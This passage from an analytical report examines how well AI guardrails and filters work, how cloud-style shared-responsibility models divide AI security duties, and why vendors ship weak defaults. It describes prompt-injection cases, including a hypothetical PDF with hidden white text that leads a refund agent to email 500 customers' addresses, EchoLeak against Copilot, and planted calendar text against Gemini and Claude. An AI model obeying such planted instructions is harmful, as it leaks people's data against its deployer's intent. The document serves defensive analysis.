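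*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs and found that filters designed for chat worked poorly against attacks planted in an agent's environment. Adding security instructions to the agent's prompt was the most effective single defence it tested, though the effect on usefulness varied by model.

Detectors catch fewer attacks when testers adapt to the filter, so Liu treats these detection rates as upper limits. Liu also set the thresholds using the same harmless text as in the test, which favours the detectors because a customer would have to choose a threshold in advance.

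### Tests of commercial filters

Unlike Liu, Tasawong and colleagues tested commercial services, but they tested filters for harmful content, not for planted instructions. They machine-translated 600 prompts from existing English test sets into seven Southeast Asian languages and had fluent speakers correct the translations.

They report false alarms and F1, a score that combines how many harmful prompts a filter catches with how many of its alerts are correct. If half of the prompts are harmful, which is roughly true of this set, the share it catches is

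F1 × (1 + false-alarm rate) ÷ (2 − F1).

For Azure in English, that is 0.575 × 1.072 ÷ 1.425, or about 43%. The table gives the results for four services.

| Service | Caught in English | False alarms in English | Caught in the other seven languages (average) | False alarms in the other seven (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 43% | 7% | 23% | 6% |
| Google Model Armor | 52% | 16% | 39% | 17% |
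| Lakera Guard | 72% | 12% | 62% | 11% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 54% | 5% | 27% | 3% |

All four did worse outside English. OpenAI's filter caught essentially nothing in Burmese, where its F1 score was zero. It also raised no false alarms there, which would reassure a company that counted only complaints. Microsoft says it trained and tested Azure's harmful-content filters on eight languages, none of them among these seven, and tells customers to do their own testing.

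These figures may not match what a customer gets by default. The services return levels instead of probabilities, and Tasawong and colleagues had to convert those levels into numbers, so their cut-off may differ from the standard setting. Two of the researchers work at Google, but favouritism seems unlikely because Google's filter had the most false alarms of the four.

Such results are hard to compare with vendors' own figures. Microsoft's and AWS's guides to their filters explain the levels but give no detection or false-alarm rates. Artificial Analysis notes that guardrail models have no common evaluation standard. It made its own comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models compared, although Artificial Analysis describes the analysis as independent.

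One maker's figure does seem to hold up. WildGuard's developers reported an F1 of 86.1 for the open filter on an English benchmark, according to Tasawong and colleagues. *Safety-Flag* found that WildGuard missed 10.9% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 13.1% of safe ones, which would give an F1 of about 88 on a balanced test. But these figures are for ordinary harmful content, and PIGuard's results show that a good score on one kind of text may be a poor guide to performance on another.

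### Do two filters help?

A customer who distrusts one filter might add another. If each misses 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. At 100 attacks a day, about one attack would get through every four days, compared with five a day with one filter.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the added filter misses half of the attacks that got past the original one, 2.5 get through each day, ten times the figure from simple multiplication. If it misses all of them, it adds no protection. The number of honest requests blocked nearly doubles, to about 19,900 a day, if either filter can block a request and their false alarms are independent.

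Filters miss some of the same attacks. Liu found that almost all of them struggled with planted text that asks for a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these attacks. The next best filter caught 39%, and none of the others Liu compared caught more than 20%.

Two products may contain the same filter. InjecGuard and PIGuard gave identical scores to every text that Liu tried. A company could also use an Azure model with its default filter and then add Azure's content check in MuleSoft's gateway or Bifrost. It would pay for two products that both rely on Microsoft's classifiers.

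Filters complement each other better when they work differently. On BIPIA, a small classifier called Sheltron caught 87% of attacks that tried to change how the agent answered the user's question, but only 16% of one type of attack involving code. One of Liu's judges caught 1% of the first group and 61% of the second. A fixed limit on refunds is even more independent, because text that fools a classifier doesn't change the refund amount.

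### NIST's proof about fixed guardrails

On June 9, 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof, by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts from a policy that forbids certain prompts and a checker, a program that verifies proofs of statements about them. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because a forbidden prompt can always be made longer. The argument then goes as follows:

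1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that one, and print the prompt.
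4. This search program would be short. It has to contain the number n, but writing down even a million takes only about 20 bits, and the rest of the program stays the same size however large n is.
5. For a large enough n, a program shorter than n bits would therefore print a prompt that no program so short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement even where it is true.

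The proof shows that any fixed checker will fail to verify some true statements about forbidden prompts. But those statements are about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. For example, the theorem applies to a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "refund", yet a simple text search enforces that policy perfectly. A filter that blocks every prompt also lets no attack through, although it would be useless.

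The conclusion that every useful filter has a gap also depends on the assumption that no fixed set of rules can fully capture what makes a prompt harmful. Vassilev argues for this assumption informally, saying that language is ambiguous enough to hide harmful intent in endless ways. That argument is plausible, and Liu's detectors did fail on unfamiliar text, but it is separate from the theorem.

Real models accept prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a complete list of the forbidden ones could exist in principle. Vassilev gives a version of the theorem for this case and points out that nobody has the resources to go through every possible prompt. This practical limit is a stronger argument against a perfect filter than the theorem is.

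The proof doesn't show how many attacks a given product misses or how hard they are to find, and NIST stresses that it doesn't give attackers a recipe. The proof also doesn't undermine the shop's $200 limit, which Vassilev would count as a guardrail, because software can compare an amount with 200 without interpreting language.

NIST's advice is reasonable whatever one thinks of the theorem. NIST recommends that deployers keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks take more resources than they are worth.

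## Does the cloud's shared-responsibility model fit AI?

No guardrail stops every attack, so deployers and vendors need to agree in advance who must prevent attacks and who must deal with the consequences. Most proposals for AI borrow the shared-responsibility model from cloud computing.

### How cloud providers divided the work

Microsoft points out that a company running its own servers handles nearly all of their security itself. A company that rents servers can't guard the building or inspect the hardware, and the provider can't decide which of the customer's employees should see the payroll. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* describes this split in the standard terms. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure that runs its services, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud.

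How the provider and customer divide responsibility depends on the kind of service. In 2011 NIST defined three kinds, which the industry calls infrastructure, platform and software "as a service". The table simplifies the usual division.

| | Rented machines | Managed platform | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
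| Application | Customer | Mostly the customer | Provider |
| Data and who may see it | Customer | Customer | Customer |

AWS began renting storage and computing power in 2006 and was using the term "shared responsibility" by the early 2010s. Businesses wanted to know which security work they would still have to do after moving to the cloud, and providers didn't want the blame for settings that customers controlled. The division of responsibility also helped sell the cloud. Microsoft argues that companies with small security teams get more protection by handing day-to-day duties to a provider.

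The model then spread through contracts, audits and training. AWS's standard customer agreement makes customers responsible for configuring its services properly. The payment-card industry's security rules require a company to record which requirements its suppliers handle and which it handles itself. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, has a widely used list of cloud controls. According to Plerion, the list covers how providers and customers should carry out and audit their respective responsibilities. People who train for cloud jobs learn the model early, and the training now extends to AI. Educative's *Security, Compliance, and Governance for AI Solutions I* includes a practice question on who must protect AI applications against prompt injection under AWS's model.

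### Customer error and "shared fate"

Critics object that the shared-responsibility model lets providers treat foreseeable mistakes as the customer's fault. Gartner predicted in 2019 that 99% of cloud security failures through 2025 would be the customer's fault. Carelessness is a good explanation when one customer exposes a storage bucket by accident, but if thousands do, the product probably makes the mistake too easy, and only the provider can change the product.

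Google's answer is "shared fate", a term its cloud division began promoting in the early 2020s. The provider is supposed to help customers meet their own security responsibilities through safer defaults, ready-made secure configurations and ongoing advice. Google also arranged for insurers to offer customers cover based on how securely those customers had set up their systems.

Shared fate better describes what a provider should do, but it remains largely a promise. Google doesn't take on liability for customers' mistakes. Its defaults have also fallen short, as when a default account gave many virtual machines sensitive permissions.

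### Who was responsible for the Capital One breach?

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, copied Capital One's data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada from the bank's storage on AWS. The FBI's criminal complaint describes three commands. The first got through a misconfigured firewall to a Capital One server and returned the credentials for a role, a set of permissions that programs on the server could use. The second used those credentials to list the bank's storage buckets, and the third copied their contents.

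AWS blamed its customer, Capital One, for the breach. In August 2019 AWS's chief information security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the cause was an error in a firewall Capital One had installed. He added that the bank had made matters worse by setting permissions that were probably broader than it intended.

Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren disagreed. In October they asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that it knew or should have known that attackers could exploit its credential service in this way. Google had added a safeguard to its equivalent service in 2013, and Microsoft had done the same in 2017. AWS released a safer version, IMDSv2, the month after the senators' letter.

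The consequences fell mainly on Capital One. Its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it $80 million in 2020 for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud. The bank later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a customer lawsuit that had also named Amazon.

The shared-responsibility model clearly makes Capital One responsible for the firewall and the permissions, which the bank controlled. It makes AWS responsible for the credential service, but that service was working as AWS had designed it. The model assigns responsibility for each part of a system, and offers little guidance when a part works as intended but makes a customer's mistake much more damaging.

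Shared fate works better for the credential service. A provider that took it seriously would have noticed that customers often misconfigure firewalls and added the safeguard when its competitors did, which would probably have made the theft much harder. But the bank would still have been at fault for giving a firewall's role access to so many customer records, and shared fate has no rule for dividing the $270 million.

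### Four versions for AI

Manral's *Generative AI* (2023), a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog, proposed an early shared-responsibility model for AI that kept the three kinds of cloud service. Oddly, it left customers of finished applications responsible for "a lot of the prompt filtering", even though the vendor hides the model from them. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* more sensibly makes the vendor responsible for the default safety filters in finished applications.

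Microsoft also keeps the three kinds of service, and divides an AI system into a platform that runs the model, an application built on it, and the way people use it. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. Microsoft advises companies to start with finished applications such as its Copilot products because they leave the customer the least to secure. This is good advice for a company with few security staff, though it also favours products that Microsoft sells. Microsoft has a separate responsibility model for agents.

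AWS had no equivalent chart for AI as of May 2026, according to the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. AWS applies its general cloud model instead. Its *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents by how much they can do and how independently they do it. A company can use the matrix to decide which controls an agent needs, but it doesn't divide those controls between the company and its vendors.

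The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) listed 243 controls and defined five roles: model provider, "orchestrated service provider", application provider, AI customer and cloud provider. An orchestrated service provider supplies AI platforms and the software that connects models to a business. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that version 1.1 has 247 controls. Each role has its own guidelines, but some duties apply to "all actors", such as setting and maintaining security baselines for AI.

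CoSAI's framework has five layers, from the business that uses the system down to the model provider. Its main rule is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI wants to prevent a familiar argument after an attack, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer and the application team blames the model.

### One malicious document

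Suppose a customer of the online shop uploads a PDF as proof of purchase. The PDF contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the refund agent to look up the last 500 customers and email their addresses to an outside account. The agent does so. The shop built the agent with an open-source framework, uses a model hosted by a cloud company, and sends its traffic through another vendor's gateway.

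Four things went wrong. The model followed the planted instruction, the framework ran the tool calls without checking them, the gateway let them through, and the shop had given a refund agent access to 500 customers' addresses and an unrestricted email tool.

The table applies each version to this case. Where a version has no role for a party, the table gives the closest role or shows that there is none.

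| | Microsoft's general model | AWS | Cloud Security Alliance | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The platform needs a filter for harmful inputs and outputs; Microsoft builds one into Azure OpenAI | No duty to prevent prompt injection | Set baselines for resisting attacks | Accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses |
| Framework maker | No separate role | No separate role | Closest role is orchestrated service provider: input checks, monitoring, incident response | Secure the framework; main responsibility for safety controls on tools |
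| Gateway vendor | No separate role | No separate role | Closest role is again orchestrated service provider | Closest role is platform provider |
| Deployer (the shop) | Protect the application and control access | Prevent prompt injection | Secure the application it built and its own use of AI | Guardrails, input checks, limits on data access, incident response |

AWS's *Prompt injection security* gives the plainest answer, stating that responsibility for preventing vulnerabilities like prompt injection "lies with the customer". AWS offers guardrails and advice, but the shop must use them. AWS also handles incidents in Bedrock itself, while customers handle those on their own side. Bedrock would have worked as designed here, so the shop would have to deal with the leak.

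Microsoft's model puts a filter on the platform side, but Azure's default filters don't look for attacks hidden in tool results, so they could miss this one if the agent opened the PDF with a tool. Whoever builds the application, in this case the shop, is responsible for inspecting traffic between the application and its tools. Microsoft's guidance on its own framework for building agents similarly makes application developers ultimately responsible for secure data flows, according to Liberty's *Ensuring Agent Safety in AI Development*. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, reads Microsoft's material on Agent 365, a Microsoft product for managing agents, as making customers responsible for the outcomes of their agents' actions.

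The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines divide the work more evenly. They ask model providers to set a baseline for robustness against attacks, and orchestration providers to handle input validation, runtime monitoring and incident response. Under this division, several parties would have had a reason to prevent the leak. But each provider chooses its own baselines and thresholds, so a provider could meet the guidelines and still sell a model that follows the instruction in the PDF.

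CoSAI comes closest to answering the question because it works through a similar case, in which a prompt injection exposes personal data from a database. It divides responsibility among the model provider, the platform, the application developer and the deploying organisation. The shop is both developer and deployer, so it gets the largest share.

CoSAI's detailed tables don't always follow its rule of one accountable party. One table assigns responsibility for each kind of text that reaches the model, and for retrieved documents on a managed platform, the entry is "Shared". If the shop's agent ran on such a platform and retrieved the PDF from storage, no single party would be accountable for the text that carried the attack.

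The framework also assigns accountability according to how independent the agent is. If a person actively monitors the agent, the application developer is accountable for its behaviour. If people step in only for exceptions, the agent platform's supplier shares that accountability. This makes some sense, because a more independent agent relies more on the platform's controls. But the shop could then shift part of the blame to the maker of its agent framework just by watching the agent less, and an open-source project that gives its code away is unlikely to accept that.

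None of the four versions gives gateway vendors a separate role, even though a gateway may hold every key and handle every tool call. CoSAI lists secure gateways among the platform provider's duties, which fits a gateway from a cloud company better than one from a specialist. The four versions also don't specify who pays. CoSAI leaves penalties and remedies to laws and contracts, and advises customers to write them into their agreements with vendors, which a small company that accepts a vendor's standard terms can't do.

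### When vendors decline to fix prompt injection

Security researchers run into the same gap when they report attacks. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, written from inside a security company, describes how vendors responded to flaws that the company's researchers had found in several AI tools over six to eight months. Almost all the vendors replied that the flaws weren't their problem. They accepted responsibility for securing the model itself but treated prompt injection, browser flaws and user error as "out of scope". The account is hard to check because the article doesn't name the vendors, and a security company benefits if vendors look careless.

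In September 2025 the security company FireTail told Google that its Gemini assistant would follow instructions written in invisible characters, for example in a calendar invitation. Google took no action, saying that the attack relied on social engineering, or deceiving a person. In February 2026 the security company LayerX reported that a planted calendar entry could lead Anthropic's Claude desktop application to run commands through its extensions. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model because users choose which extensions to install and what permissions to give them.

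Anthropic's reason resembles Anyscale's argument that users had to keep Ray in a safe place, but the argument works better for Ray, which a company can put behind a firewall. An assistant that reads calendars has to read entries that other people write. Google's reason is even weaker when the invisible text affects only the model, because the user sees nothing suspicious.

Vendors have a good reason not to treat every successful prompt injection as a vulnerability. A vulnerability can normally be fixed so that the attack stops working. But if a vendor trains a model to refuse one planted sentence, an attacker can try another, so a vendor that treated each working sentence as a separate vulnerability would never finish fixing them.

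Microsoft's response to an attack called EchoLeak suggests how to divide responsibility between vendor and customer. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that an email with planted instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a company's internal data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft gave the flaw an official vulnerability number and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it on its own servers. The attack sent the data out through an image link that the application loaded automatically. Microsoft could block that route even though no one can make a model immune to planted text. Customers couldn't have blocked it themselves because Copilot is a finished application.

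A vendor can reasonably decline to promise that its model will never follow a planted instruction, but it has much less excuse for leaving open a path in its own product that lets the instruction do damage.

### Testing the analogy

The case for copying the cloud's model can be written as an argument:

1. In the cloud, dividing security duties by layer worked because each duty went to the party that controlled the layer.
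2. AI systems also have layers that different parties control.
3. The party that controls an AI layer can secure it, and can tell the other parties what they may rely on, about as well as in the cloud.
4. AI should therefore divide security duties by layer too.

The claim about the cloud is mostly right, apart from the exception that Capital One exposed. AI clearly has layers too. But the argument depends on whether the parties can secure those layers and explain what they have secured, and AI differs from the cloud in four ways that affect whether they can.

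**AI has more parties.** The original model has two parties and one boundary. The Cloud Security Alliance's five roles could have up to 10 boundaries, one between each pair, although few systems would have a separate company in every role. Oracle notes that the cloud company hosting a model may not have built it. Tools add more parties, and separate data-processing terms apply when an Azure agent uses an outside service. *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, the proposal for CoSAI's framework, adds that agents act across organisational boundaries.

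This makes responsibility harder to assign, but it doesn't defeat the analogy. Car makers and builders also depend on long chains of suppliers, which they manage through contracts and inspections. ISACA, an association for auditors and security managers, published a shared-responsibility model for AI that compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealer and the customer to the driver, who is responsible for how the car is driven. The comparison explains the supply chain well but is unfair to the customer, because an outsider can take control of an AI system by planting instructions in text it reads, a risk drivers don't normally face.

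**Nobody can fully specify how a model will behave.** A cloud company can state that one customer's virtual machine can't read another's memory, and a single counterexample shows that something is broken. A model provider can at best report how often its model resists certain attacks. Suppose it resists 98% of planted instructions, and that each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 100 documents has a chance of

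1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

of getting at least one past it. The provider could keep its promise and the shop would still very probably lose data. Such a figure would nonetheless help the shop, because it would show that the shop needs other protection.

**Models mix instructions and data.** AWS compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form. AWS argues that database companies supply a secure engine, and customers have to write their applications to prevent this.

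But an application developer can prevent SQL injection reliably. With a parameterised query, the developer sends the command and the customer's name separately, and the database never treats the name as a command. Models have no equivalent, because the shop's instructions and the text of the PDF reach the model as one sequence of words, and the model may follow either. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection in December 2025 for much the same reason. AWS's advice on prompt injection lists parameterised queries among its recommended practices, but they only help protect the database and do nothing to stop a model from obeying a PDF.

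AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises its advice to NIST, acknowledges that prompt injection can override a developer's instructions and that a model cannot reliably enforce access limits. It recommends fixed controls outside the agent to limit which tools the agent can use and which data it can reach. The shop could let the agent see only the current customer's record and send email only to that customer's address. The planted instruction would then fail even if the model followed it.

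AWS could therefore reasonably hold the shop responsible for limiting what a hijacked agent can do, but not for preventing prompt injection altogether, which nobody can do. The model provider can retrain the model to resist injection better, but the shop can't.

**The provider can change the model a customer is using.** AWS notes that model updates can alter behaviour, and advises customers to retest their agents after each one. The shop might test its agent thoroughly in March and have an agent that behaves differently in April, even though the shop changed nothing. Cloud companies also update their other systems constantly, but they try to keep them behaving the same way for existing programs, which is partly why AWS kept its old credential service running for years.

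Model providers can reduce this problem by offering versions that don't change and giving notice before retiring them. It would then be fair to make the provider responsible for announcing changes and the shop responsible for testing them, though a shop with no security staff would probably still skip the tests.

### Were the cloud's lines clearer at first?

Defenders of the analogy reply that the cloud's boundaries were also unclear at first. Security Boulevard describes confusion over whether the provider or the customer was liable for a breach, and compares AI today with the cloud 10 to 15 years ago. On this view, clarifying the boundaries for AI will take time, some disputes and better documents. Oracle likewise sees AI as an extension of the cloud model.

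The reply is convincing about the number of parties. Customers and vendors can negotiate boundaries, auditors can learn to check them, and later versions of CoSAI's tables can remove the contradictions. The reply also works fairly well for model updates, since a notice period is an ordinary contract term.

Shared responsibility works much less well for prompt injection. Early cloud customers were often confused about who should handle a security task, but someone could usually do it. An administrator who learned that customers were responsible for storage settings could make a bucket private, and it would stay private. A company that learns it must prevent prompt injection still can't do so reliably. Better documentation won't change this, but better models or a dependable way to separate instructions from data might.

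In the meantime, a workable division would give each party responsibility for what it can control. The model provider would publish how often its model follows planted instructions and give notice of changes. Framework makers and gateway vendors would check tool calls outside the model by default, and the shop would decide what the agent may reach. Most of this is compatible with CoSAI's framework, and, as in Google's shared fate, vendors would make the customer's part easier. The framework makers' part is the weak point, because the frameworks that Dantuluri and Sundi scored omitted these checks by default, so the shop has to write them itself unless its gateway supplies them.

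## What do vendors gain from their defaults, and can customers leave?

The company that chooses a default seldom suffers the damage that default causes, which explains weak defaults like these better than ignorance does. Anyscale left Ray's new login off by default two years after Bishop Fox had reported the danger of not having one.

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates this with cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, for whom it was almost impossible to meet. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security. In general, Anderson expects problems wherever the party that can protect a system isn't the one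 that suffers when it fails.

The online shop is in the same position as the British bank customer. If planted text makes its refund agent email 500 customers' addresses to a stranger, the shop has to answer to those customers and to regulators. The framework's maker loses nothing unless a contract, a court or its own customers make it pay.

### When a weak default pays

An easy default is worth money to a vendor. New customers get started faster, fewer of them give up during a trial, and the support staff answer fewer questions. Suppose this adds $20 a year to the vendor's margin on each customer. Suppose also that the weak default adds 1 percentage point to the customer's yearly chance of a breach, and that a breach costs $50,000. If the vendor bears a share s of that loss, it prefers the weak default when

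20 > s × 0.01 × 50,000, which means s < 0.04.

The weak default yields $20 a year but costs $500 a year on average, so it is a net loss overall. It is still profitable for any vendor that bears less than 4% of the loss.

In practice, vendors often bear less than 4% of a customer's loss. Contracts for online software commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees, so a customer who pays $1,000 a year could recover at most about 2% of a $50,000 loss. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability altogether, so the maker of a free framework bears almost none of the loss.

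Making vendors fully liable wouldn't solve the problem if they couldn't pay. Suppose a gateway vendor has 10,000 customers and one flaw costs each of them $50,000 at once, for a total of $500 million. If the vendor is a young company with $20 million, it could pay only 4% of that, whatever its contracts promised.

Compensation is only one of the costs that can lead a vendor to change a weak default. Since 4% of $50,000 is $2,000, the default becomes unprofitable once a breach costs the vendor $2,000 in any form. A vendor that earns $1,000 a year from the shop would lose that much if the shop left two years early. Concern for reputation could therefore provide much of the deterrence that liability would, but only if customers can tell which vendor was at fault and can afford to leave.

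Anderson also attributed weak defaults to the race for developers. A platform with many users attracts more developers, whose applications attract more users, so a small early lead can grow into dominance. Compulsory security makes applications harder to write, so a platform that requires it may lose developers to one that doesn't. Anderson called shipping early and fixing the product later "perfectly rational behaviour" in such markets. MCP's maintainers reasoned similarly in 2025, when they recommended automatic registration because manual registration would create friction.

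If this explanation is right, we would expect vendors to tighten their defaults once they have won their users. Ray and MCP have both tightened theirs, but that is weak evidence, because attacks and criticism also gave them reason to.

### Quality that buyers can't see

Anderson also used the economist George Akerlof's 1970 theory of markets in which sellers know more than buyers. If a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, buyers who can't tell them apart will offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad cars are for sale. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

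Another copy of a software product costs almost nothing to make, so the seller of a good guardrail, unlike the seller of a good used car, doesn't have to withdraw it when the price falls. The seller is more likely to cut back on work that no buyer would notice, such as testing against new attacks.

Guardrail buyers have trouble judging quality. When the security company Check Point (2025) announced that it was buying Lakera, it said Lakera's platform had detection rates above 98%, false positives below 0.5% and support for more than 100 languages. In tests by Tasawong and colleagues, Lakera Guard caught only 72% of harmful content in English, with 12% false positives. Both sets of figures could be correct, because that study tested harmful content, while Check Point didn't name the test behind its detection rate. A buyer with only the vendor's figures can't tell how the product would handle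 its own customers' messages.

Prices are also hard to compare. Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS*, an entry on the AI security suite from Palo Alto Networks, lists no public price. The index plans to test products in a laboratory but had no results as of early November 2026.

Tests help only if the tester has a reason to be strict. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the government evaluated products it would rely on itself. European governments later let vendors pay for the evaluation, and the international Common Criteria scheme kept that arrangement. Anderson pointed out that vendors could then shop around for the most lenient laboratory. A laboratory could in theory lose its licence, but Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found none of the results satisfactory. A buyers' group or an insurer would be a better sponsor for guardrail tests than a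 guardrail vendor.

### Large buyers and insurers push back

Some customers are big enough to make demands. Patrick Opet, the security chief of the bank JPMorganChase, complained in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (April 2025) that competition had led software companies to prioritize new features over security. The bank's suppliers had suffered several incidents in three years, and the bank had cut off some suppliers while it dealt with the damage. Opet asked suppliers for secure defaults and for continuous evidence that their controls worked, instead of a yearly compliance check. He also urged other buyers to reject risky connections between suppliers' services and their own systems.

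A small shop can't send its gateway vendor a list of demands, but it can benefit from a bank's if the vendor responds by changing the default for everyone. The shop then gets the same protection for free. It gains nothing if the vendor instead gives the bank a special configuration or a more expensive edition.

Insurers could put similar pressure on much smaller companies. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, explains that applicants for ordinary cyber insurance fill in a long questionnaire about their safeguards, and better safeguards bring a lower premium. Diana Kelley, the security chief of the agent-security company Noma, told IT Brew (2025) that insurers will probably want runtime guardrails from companies that use agents. Kelley also told TechTarget that underwriters, who used to accept the customer's word, now ask for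 documents proving that controls work.

Noma sells agent security, so it would benefit from such requirements. The requirements could also make guardrails standard without making anyone much safer. PIGuard caught 2% of AgentDojo's attacks at the threshold Liu used, but a customer using that threshold could still truthfully tell an insurer that PIGuard was switched on.

*RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study of insurers' regulatory filings by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND. They found that some insurers exclude AI losses, but most of the market had not stated a position. Cyber insurers are revising their policies because AI agents make it harder to decide what counts as a hack, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026).

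Insurers that want to exclude AI from general liability policies can use standard wording. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three clauses from Verisk, which supplies policy wording to insurers. The clauses exclude various combinations of bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) caused by generative AI. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors or cover professional mistakes. A Verisk executive who helped write the three clauses didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will charge extra for the risk instead of excluding it.

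Insurers' choice between covering AI losses and excluding them matters to vendors. An exclusion leaves the loss with the company using the AI and doesn't change the vendor's share. An insurer that covers the loss sees claims from many companies, so it could learn which gateways and guardrails fail most often, which buyers can't see for themselves. Insurers that exclude AI have much less reason to learn this. An insurer that pays a claim may also be able to sue the vendor to recover the money.

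Competition can also push vendors towards security, but mainly where buyers can see the difference. Buyers can easily check during a trial whether login is on by default, but they won't notice that one filter misses twice as many attacks as another until something goes wrong.

### Protections that cost extra

Vendors also earn money by reserving some protections for customers who pay more. Maxim AI offers guardrails only in the paid edition of its gateway. Cloudflare, which protects websites, detects AI services on a customer's site under every plan. But the feature that flags prompt injection and personal data in those services' traffic is a paid extra for Enterprise customers, according to Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026). Check Point sells Lakera's filter under a new name, with a separate tier that also finds a customer's AI agents and assesses their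 risks.

The vendors have a fair case for charging. Running a model to filter every message uses computing power that somebody has to pay for, and large customers' fees can support a free edition for everyone else. Check Point's tier is especially easy to defend, since a company with three agents doesn't need software to find them.

But small customers face many of the same attacks and have fewer people to deal with them. Anderson quoted the French economist Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1849 about railway companies that ran third-class carriages without roofs. Roofs would have been cheap, but the companies left them off so that passengers who could afford second class wouldn't travel in third. Anderson noted that software vendors often do the same by disabling features that the cheap version already contains.

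A reasonable way to tell the two cases apart is by what the protection costs the vendor to supply. Logins, short-lived keys and limits on tool calls cost very little per customer, so charging extra for them looks like selling an incomplete product. Charging for a filter, which costs more to run, is easier to justify. But running costs alone don't explain why Cloudflare limits its filter to Enterprise customers, because a small customer could pay by the message.

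### Selling the remedy

Many companies that publish research on AI threats also sell protection against them. When Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced a new version of Prisma AIRS on October 28, 2025, it warned that 78% of organisations were "transforming with AI" but only 6% had the guardrails to do so securely, and offered the product as the answer. In a guide to the best guardrails for cybersecurity, Future AGI identifies a gap in the market and says its own product fills it.

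Lakera collects attacks through Gandalf, a public game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. Check Point credits the game with more than 80 million attack patterns, which help improve Lakera's paid filter.

Customers would know much less about the risks of vendors' defaults without companies that sell security products or services. Bishop Fox reported that Ray had no login, Oligo found the attacks on Ray, Wiz counted the exposed LiteLLM gateways, and Datadog has measured how rarely customers change their settings. These companies can do this work partly because they see many customers' systems, and few other organisations would pay for it.

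The bias in vendors' research probably comes more from their choice of subject than from false results. A company that sells filters has more reason to study attacks that filters catch than to publish a study showing that narrower credentials would help more. Buyers therefore learn mostly about threats that vendors sell protection against, which may partly explain why they find so few products for recovering from an attack.

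Vendor research is most trustworthy when outsiders can repeat it. A rival could check Wiz's count of exposed gateways by scanning the internet. The 6% figure is much less useful because it depends on what counts as having the right guardrails.

### What leaving would cost

A switching cost is everything a customer gives up or spends to move from one product to another, including staff time and the risk of mistakes. The table uses invented switching costs to show what work the shop might face if it replaced its gateway after two years.

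| What ties the shop to the gateway | What leaving involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rewrite refund limits, tool permissions and filter thresholds in another format, then test them | $12,000 |
| Logs | Keep the old records readable and rebuild the reports that use them | $4,000 |
| Identity links | Give every agent a new identity and new credentials | $5,000 |
| Staff training | Learn the new product | $3,000 |
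| Audit evidence | Show auditors and insurers that the new product meets their requirements | $6,000 |

Rules are hard to move to another vendor because a literal translation may be wrong. For example, the "high" filter setting has opposite effects on Azure and Bedrock. Audit evidence also ties customers to a vendor because some security scanners check a particular product's settings. If insurers demand documented proof of controls, this tie will get stronger.

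Switching would cost the shop a total of $30,000. Over the whole relationship, the vendor can therefore charge it up to that much more than an equally good rival would before the shop gains by leaving. Anderson cites a more general result from economics, that the value of a company's customer base should equal the total cost of all its customers switching to a competitor.

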